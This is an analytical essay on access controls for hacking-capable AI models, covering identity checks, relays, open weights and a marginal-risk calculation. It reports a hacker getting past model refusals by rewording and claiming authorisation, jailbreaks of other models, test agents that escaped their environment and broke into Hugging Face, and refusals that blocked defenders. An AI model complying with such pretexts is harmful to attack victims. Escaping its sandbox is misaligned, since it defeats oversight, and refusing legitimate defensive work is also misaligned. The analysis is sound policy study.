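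The identity requirement has no computing threshold, so a foreigner renting one machine would face a check whatever they ran on it. That could help the police trace someone who attacked a company with an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards. The check wouldn't apply to Americans, to foreign companies renting out their own processors, or to anyone using a suitable machine at home.

Relays probably fall outside the rule too, because it covers services on which customers can run software of their choice, whereas a relay sells answers from someone else's model. But a foreigner who opened AWS accounts to supply a relay would have to pass AWS's identity check, which might make those accounts harder to get.

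Companies that would have to carry out the checks objected to parts of the rule. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) argues that companies should be able to rely on customers' own statements when deciding whether to report AI training. This would protect privacy by sparing companies from inspecting customers' work, but criminals could easily lie.

The rule apparently remains a proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as not enacted, though the entry relies on a copy from March 2025. The rule lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the reports on AI training and the checks by foreign resellers. An order from January 2021 calls for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and the White House still listed it as part of its policy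 on cyberattacks in March 2025. The government could therefore still finish that part of the rule, but there is no sign that it has.

### Asking universities to vouch for biologists

A user's identity matters more for tools that design proteins. Software often can't predict what a new protein will do, so a filter that checks only the design may miss a dangerous one. In February 2026, Feldman and colleagues proposed a three-tier know-your-customer system for these tools.

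In the first tier, universities and other research institutions vouch for their scientists and take responsibility for vetting them. In the second, software compares each design with known dangerous sequences. In the third, the operator looks for behaviour that doesn't fit the user's stated research. For example, the operator might call a plant scientist who began designing variants of a human virus.

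A university knows its staff much better than a company knows a customer from a passport photo alone. But some dangerous people have excellent credentials. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Such a scientist would have passed the first tier easily, so stopping them would have depended on the other two.

The system would also disadvantage scientists who work independently or at little-known institutions, because they may have nobody to vouch for them. It only works for tools that run on an operator's servers, since someone who has downloaded a tool can use it without passing through the tiers.

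### Using someone else's identity

The simplest way round an identity check is to borrow, buy or steal another person's identity. A company can reduce this by inspecting documents more carefully, but it can't easily detect a real person who passes the check and then hands over the account.

Identity checks still raise the cost of each account. The reseller from the previous section sold $100 of promotional credit for $10. If each account also needed an identity that cost $30 (an invented figure), the reseller would lose at least $20 per account. An attacker who wanted one account for an $85 attempt on a company's network would pay $115, and the extra $30 is unlikely to deter them.

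A limit of one account per person, like OpenAI's, has a similar effect. Anthropic once found a reseller's network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If Anthropic had checked every account and applied the same limit, the reseller would have needed documents from more than 20,000 people. Identity checks therefore work better against large resellers than against individual attackers, though individuals would find it somewhat harder to hide if the resellers closed.

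Checks can also help after an attack. Even if the account holder only lent out their identity, the police have someone to question. An investigation comes too late to protect the first victim, but the prospect of one may deter criminals the police can reach. It is much less likely to deter a state-backed group.

Identity checks can fail because of a provider's own technical faults. OpenAI found such a fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It hasn't disclosed how many accounts were affected or whether anyone unsuitable got in.

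### Stealing an account that has already passed

A thief who takes over a verified customer's account doesn't have to pass the identity check, so the check also depends on account security. This is why OpenAI requires physical security keys, without which a stolen password is useless. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members without a key return to the normal level of access.

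Keys for software are harder to protect because programs have to use them without a person present. Anthropic requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to replace API keys at least every seven days. This is safer than using a permanent key, but thieves can still run up huge bills in a day.

From December 15, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which a customer's computer proves which system it belongs to and receives a temporary credential. A stolen credential works only for a short time, but an attacker who controls the computer can keep requesting new ones.

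Spending limits help when these measures fail, though a limit high enough for a busy security team may leave room for several attacks.

### Sharing access after the check

A verified customer can also sell or give other people access to the account. OpenAI prohibits Daybreak customers from reselling access or passing other people's requests through it. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a security firm offers using its verified access. In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude and review the work before the client receives it. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that would let clients prompt Claude themselves.

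These rules are only useful if the provider can spot violations. Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data, and it limits how many people at each organisation can use the two higher tiers. If 75 testers appeared to be working around the clock on thousands of unrelated targets, Anthropic would have good reason to suspect resale, but a firm that served one bad client would be much harder to notice.

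Governments could also require resellers to identify their customers and share what they know when a provider reports misuse. This could work with lawful aggregators such as OpenRouter, which have a business to protect. But relay operators already break the provider's terms, often anonymously, and would probably ignore this requirement too.

### What honest customers lose

People who verify their identity have to trust another company with their documents. For Claude, that company is Persona Identities, which collects and stores the ID and selfie. Anthropic can look at the records, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't keep copies of the images or train models on them. This keeps the images in fewer places, but a break-in at one verification company could expose documents from customers of many services, and a passport is harder to replace than a password. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic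 Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about this concentration of identity data.

Gizmodo describes an angry public reaction in June, when Anthropic's privacy policy first mentioned the checks. Some critics feared that people would soon have to identify themselves to a technology company before using any online service. Anthropic's checks are much narrower, but it hasn't disclosed what share of Claude users it will ask for ID, so outsiders can't easily tell how many people give up their anonymity.

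Model safeguards also hinder security researchers. Many defenders have met high refusal rates when using leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Trusted-access programmes offset this, but only for researchers who qualify.

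Neither company accepts individual applications for its more powerful tiers. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can get Red Team Access only if it has existed for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two weeks but says it is currently taking longer. These requirements are sensible for access to a model that writes exploits, but a talented newcomer may fail them more often than an established company with mediocre staff.

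People who fail OpenAI's identity check may never learn why, because its support staff can't explain the details of a verification decision or override it. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, a long-time customer describes passing the ID scan and then being refused access with no explanation and no second attempt. We can't tell from one complaint how often this happens. Secrecy hurts honest applicants, but a detailed explanation would help dishonest ones do better next time.

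Customers in excluded countries may have no way to qualify. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from supported countries, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the risks Anthropic considers when judging an organisation, including that someone might divert the model to another use or that a government might compel the organisation to hand over access. Government compulsion is a serious concern because honest employees may be unable to refuse. But a hospital in an excluded country faces many of the same attackers as hospitals elsewhere and has fewer tools to stop them.

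Excluding countries also sends ordinary customers to relays, where their traffic makes attackers harder to find. If Anthropic sold its less dangerous models in more countries and checked who was buying, some honest customers would leave the relays, making attackers there somewhat easier to find. But Anthropic would then have to accept the national security risks that led it to exclude those countries.

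### Do the checks reduce misuse?

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their checks in detail but give no figures for the misuse they prevented. OpenAI's 95% completion rate shows how much approved customers gain from Daybreak Red, but not how many attackers applied, how many OpenAI turned away, or what the rejected attackers did next.

There is better evidence that identity checks haven't stopped the resale of ordinary models. In their audit, Wu and colleagues found that some cheap relays delivered the real GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, well after both companies had started checking some customers' identities. The relays may have used accounts that were never checked, so the problem is mainly that the checks don't cover every account. The audit also doesn't show that relays can get the restricted security models, which far fewer accounts can use.

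Companies that sell identity checks, and the trade publications that serve the industry, have an interest in saying that the checks work. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggests that OpenAI wanted to block developers in hostile countries and stop one developer from acting for several organisations. Those aims are plausible, but an analyst's guess about them isn't evidence that the checks achieved them. A seller's count of the forged documents it caught would also be weak evidence, because it would omit the forgeries that got through and wouldn't show what the people using forged documents intended to do.

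A provider could test an identity check by applying it to a random half of its new accounts. If the provider later banned 1% of the unchecked accounts for misuse and 0.4% of the checked ones, the check would seem to have reduced misuse on that service by 60%. However, some attackers might have gone elsewhere, and some who passed the check might have become harder to spot.

Anthropic could make a rougher comparison with data it probably has. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied were all banned before the April identity checks began. Anthropic could examine a similar set of accounts banned over the following year and record how many of the users had passed a check, and whether each had used their own identity.

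## How much does closing one route help if the others stay open?

An attacker who fails an identity check or loses an account can try another provider, buy access from a relay or download a model. Closing one route therefore helps only to the extent that the attacker's next best option is worse. If the two are about equally useful, the attacker loses only a little time.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against services that spread malware. As police shut down some programs, criminals moved to one called Rhadamanthys, which steals data from infected computers. When police took down Rhadamanthys in November 2025, its customers looked for a replacement. They had several options, but the security company Proofpoint noted that they had to spend time and effort adapting their attacks. Closing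 one route can therefore be worthwhile even if others stay open, as long as switching is slow or expensive.

Attackers can also switch between API-served models. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, couldn't finish a hacking benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 are easier to get past. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks for them that work on many kinds of request. An attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, so Anthropic's strictness protects the public less if another company's model can do the same job.

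### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to judge how much risk open-weight models add to what already exists. Some of them worked for organisations that publish or host open weights, including Meta and Hugging Face. Their framework has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
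2. Work out how much risk there would be without open-weight models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could improve the defences in response.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had programs for this, and defenders could run the same programs or pay outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models for the task, so they judged the marginal risk to be low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and there were already victims.

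The first judgement is out of date because open-weight models can now find and exploit flaws that their 2024 predecessors couldn't. It also relied on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, which is part of what people now disagree about.

Substitution matters at the fourth step, where an analyst can compare open weights with a release through an API as well as with a world without AI. Kapoor and colleagues say the analyst has to examine how well an API's safeguards work rather than assume it is safe. A provider may struggle, for example, to tell a criminal looking for flaws from a programmer doing the same thing. Today the comparison should also include relays and stolen accounts, because attackers use them to reach API-served models.

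The framework doesn't include a way to weigh the benefits of publishing a model against the added risk, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. It is still a demanding standard, and six of the seven earlier studies Kapoor and colleagues checked had left the analysis incomplete.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the routes interact. All the numbers are invented.

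Suppose an attacker wants to break into a particular company's network. Let s be the chance that a model can do the task, and b the chance that someone blocks the attacker from using it. The route is then worth

s × (1 − b)

The API-served model has a 60% chance of doing the task. Its provider blocks 80% of attackers who come directly, but only 50% of those who come through a relay. The open-weight model has a 40% chance, but nobody can block attackers from using it. Without AI, the attacker has a 10% chance of doing the task.

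- Direct API: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- Relay: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Open weights: 0.4 × 1 = 0.40
- No AI: 0.10

The table shows what happens as the models improve.

| | Direct API | Relay | Open weights | Best option | Best option with the relay closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| API-served model improves to 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Open-weight model also reaches 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

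Closing the relay alone changes nothing, because the attacker already prefers open weights. Removing only the open-weight model, if anyone could, would lower the attacker's best option to 0.30. Doing both would lower it to 0.12. So a measure that looks useless by itself can matter a good deal when combined with another.

Once the API-served model improves, the relay becomes the attacker's best option, and closing it lowers the attacker's chance of success from 0.45 to 0.40. The provider could get the same benefit by blocking 56% of attackers on the relay instead of 50%, because open weights would then be a slightly better option for them. Blocking more than that would gain nothing on this task.

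The total benefit of API controls is larger than those five points, though. If the provider blocked nobody, the attacker would use the API directly and succeed 90% of the time. The existing controls halve that rate, even with the relay open.

When the open-weight model also reaches 0.9, API controls no longer limit this task, though they may still limit harder ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports Z.ai's own tests, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. These scores aren't chances of success in a real attack, but if they were, an attacker would do better with Mythos 5 only when the risk of being blocked was below about 30%.

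### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a block ends the attempt, but an attacker blocked on a relay can often fall back on open weights. If the attacker has time for one fallback, trying the relay and then open weights gives a success probability of 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50 with the first set of numbers. If the relay is closed, trying the direct API first gives 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.44, so closing the relay lowers the attacker's chances by six percentage points instead of zero. The last row of the table doesn't change, because the open-weight model there is as good as the other one and the relay adds nothing. The formula also ignores attackers who split a task between an API-served model and an open-weight one.

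Cost is missing too. In Epoch AI's test on Firefox, each successful attack with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 in computing. But *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports total research spending of over $100,000, including experiments to build a realistic test environment. A similar sum spent attacking Chrome produced nothing. The team wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but few such hackers could spend that much before their first success.

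The formula also leaves out what happens after the attack. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that logging was the main drawback for attackers of using a leading closed model. Even an attacker with a fake account and a good jailbreak left a record of their methods and targets, which the provider could read later. If two routes offer the same chance of success, an attacker who worries about that record will choose the one without logs.

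The values also depend on the attacker's skill and how well the target is defended. Defenders can use the same models to lower s for everyone.

### Novices, criminal groups and states

A novice's most important route is probably a leading API-served model, reached in whatever way is easiest. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker gave vague instructions and left Claude to research the targets and write the exploits. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, said the work was authorised, and got help.

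So b was close to zero in this case, and closing relays would have done little to raise it. The provider would have had to recognise that the work wasn't authorised, which it can't tell from the wording alone. Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model run locally. That may be true of simple break-ins, but nobody has tested it. A novice who relies on the model's reasoning probably loses more by using a weaker one than an expert does, especially in biology.

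Open weights probably matter most to a skilled criminal group. Its members can help a model that gets stuck, which makes up for some of the difference in ability between open and closed models, and they have good reason to avoid a provider's logs. Saxe estimates that a group could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight NVIDIA H200 data-centre chips. That is expensive for an individual but not for a successful ransomware gang. Closing relays would inconvenience such a group mainly when it needed something that only the newest closed models could do.

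Most of the attackers whose models investigators have identified used hosted ones, so the known cases don't yet fit this account very well. A commenter on Saxe's essay was surprised that criminals hadn't taken up DeepSeek's V4 models more, and suggested that large models are still difficult to set up. Saxe expects criminals to get around this by selling each other private access to open-weight models, as they do with malware. If that happens, a novice could also get an unmonitored model without owning any hardware, and the difference between the two kinds of attacker would shrink.

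A state has a much better alternative to AI in its own hackers. If they succeed half the time, no route in the first two rows of the table would improve on that, although a model could let them attack more targets. A state can also afford to run any open-weight model, and no provider can prevent it. Providers can affect access to the newest closed models, so disguised accounts probably matter most here while those models are ahead. Stealing the weights would be even better for the state, since it would get a 0.9 model with no risk of being blocked. Identity checks are unlikely to stop a government that can supply its agents with real documents, so protecting the weights and watching for unusual use matter more.

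### Is a delay of a few months worth having?

Uren argues that restricting one leading model is moot because open-weight models are close behind. He thinks ordinary hacking no longer requires the best model, and he calls trying to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He says governments should prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, mostly by improving the security of government and private systems.

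The last row of the table supports this argument, but the second row doesn't. Uren wrote in June 2026, when Mythos was well ahead of any open-weight model at hacking. The weights of a model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests came out in November, and running it takes far more than a desktop computer. Uren was probably right at the time about simple break-ins. For the tasks that made people worry about Mythos, restrictions delayed access by several months.

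AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models a "preparation time" for defenders. In the example, each month of delay keeps attackers in the second row. If they made 100 attempts a month, 45 would succeed instead of 90, so a five-month delay would prevent 225 successful attacks. Some attackers would try again later. The benefit outlasts the delay only if defenders use the time to strengthen their defenses. For example, if they fixed enough flaws to lower attackers' chance of success with the open-weight model from 0.9 to 0.6, they would still prevent 30 attacks a month after the delay ended.

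Defenders did use the time after April. According to Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, trusted organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But those vulnerabilities still have to be fixed, and publishing a fix can help attackers who act before users install it. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to turn Firefox's published fixes into a working attack, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. A head start that produces thousands of fixes could therefore make organisations that are slow to install updates less safe for a while.

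Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, doubts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the delay mattered so much. In early autumn, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. Attacks would have increased, but this would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed.

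Critical flaws then surfaced in widely used software, including GitLab, in a wave people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by the argument but is now nervous about it, and no longer thinks "fine" was the right word. The wave doesn't settle the question, because defenders doing their job reported some of the flaws, and the number of flaws doesn't show how many attacks involved open-weight models.

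Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in a crime. To use the Firefox attack, a criminal has to set up a website and get people to visit it. So s should be the chance of completing the whole crime. A model that succeeds in writing an exploit 90% of the time may raise that chance by much less.

The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with strong hacking skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Lambert also expects an acceleration but thinks people will cope with it.

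Restrictions that delay attackers also keep models from many defenders. Saxe objects that the US government shut off Mythos, which ran on servers where Anthropic could watch for misuse, just as attackers were getting a strong model that nobody could watch. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai makes a similar argument for publishing GLM-5.3, saying it wants small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced defensive tools, not only a few organisations. Z.ai also benefits commercially when people use its models, but volunteers who maintain important software do often lack the staff to apply for special access.

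### Delangue and Papadatos on who gains more

Restrictions on closed models can also block defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into its systems. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the company said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, because a closed one had refused to help. *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文* (Bao 鲍) gives more detail from an article by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part and left more than 17,000 events in the logs. The company's commercial security tool, built on Claude Code, couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker asking for help. The team switched to a model that NVIDIA had built from GLM-5.2, set their own rules for it, and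 reconstructed the attack.

In September, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made the case for open models to the UN Security Council, where he said the danger was asymmetry between attackers and defenders, according to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026). He argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that claim overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't, and he thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

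In the example, the attacker's best option doubles from 0.45 to 0.90 when the open-weight model catches up. For Delangue to be right about this task, defenders would have to use the same model to cut attackers' success by at least half. That seems possible where one fix protects many people. Ament and colleagues' attacks on the latest Firefox versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw. They told Mozilla, and an update on October 27 fixed the flaw for everyone who installed the new version.

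It is much less likely where each organisation has to protect itself. Suppose better defences reach 80% of organisations and lower an attacker's chance of success there to 0.30, while the other 20% stay at 0.90. The average is 0.42, slightly lower than before the weights came out. But attackers can switch targets as well as models, and many would go after the unprotected 20%. This supports Papadatos's worry about hospitals.

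The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders need a model that won't refuse them in an emergency, but weaker evidence that the model has to be public. A closed model with fewer restrictions for approved defenders might also have worked, if Hugging Face had got approval before the attack.

### Measures that work on every route

Nobody can close the open-weight route after a release, so some proposals focus on the decision to publish. Perrigo reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants governments to test every model above a certain level of ability, open or closed, before release. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes shared standards that become stricter as models become more capable. Some weights might go only to verified users with an approved purpose.

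One developer's caution also achieves little if another soon publishes an equally capable model. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 for extra safety tests, but Özcan and colleagues point out that within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. A test required in only one country would have the same weakness.

Other measures make the attack itself harder, whichever model the attacker uses. Ament and colleagues recommend that software developers keep security fixes private until release, and release them faster. Özcan and colleagues want stronger security for infrastructure such as power grids, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In the example, a measure that halved s on every route would lower the attacker's best option from 0.45 to about 0.23, and switching models wouldn't help. But an attacker might find a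 DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders, so screening also works best when nearly every supplier adopts it.
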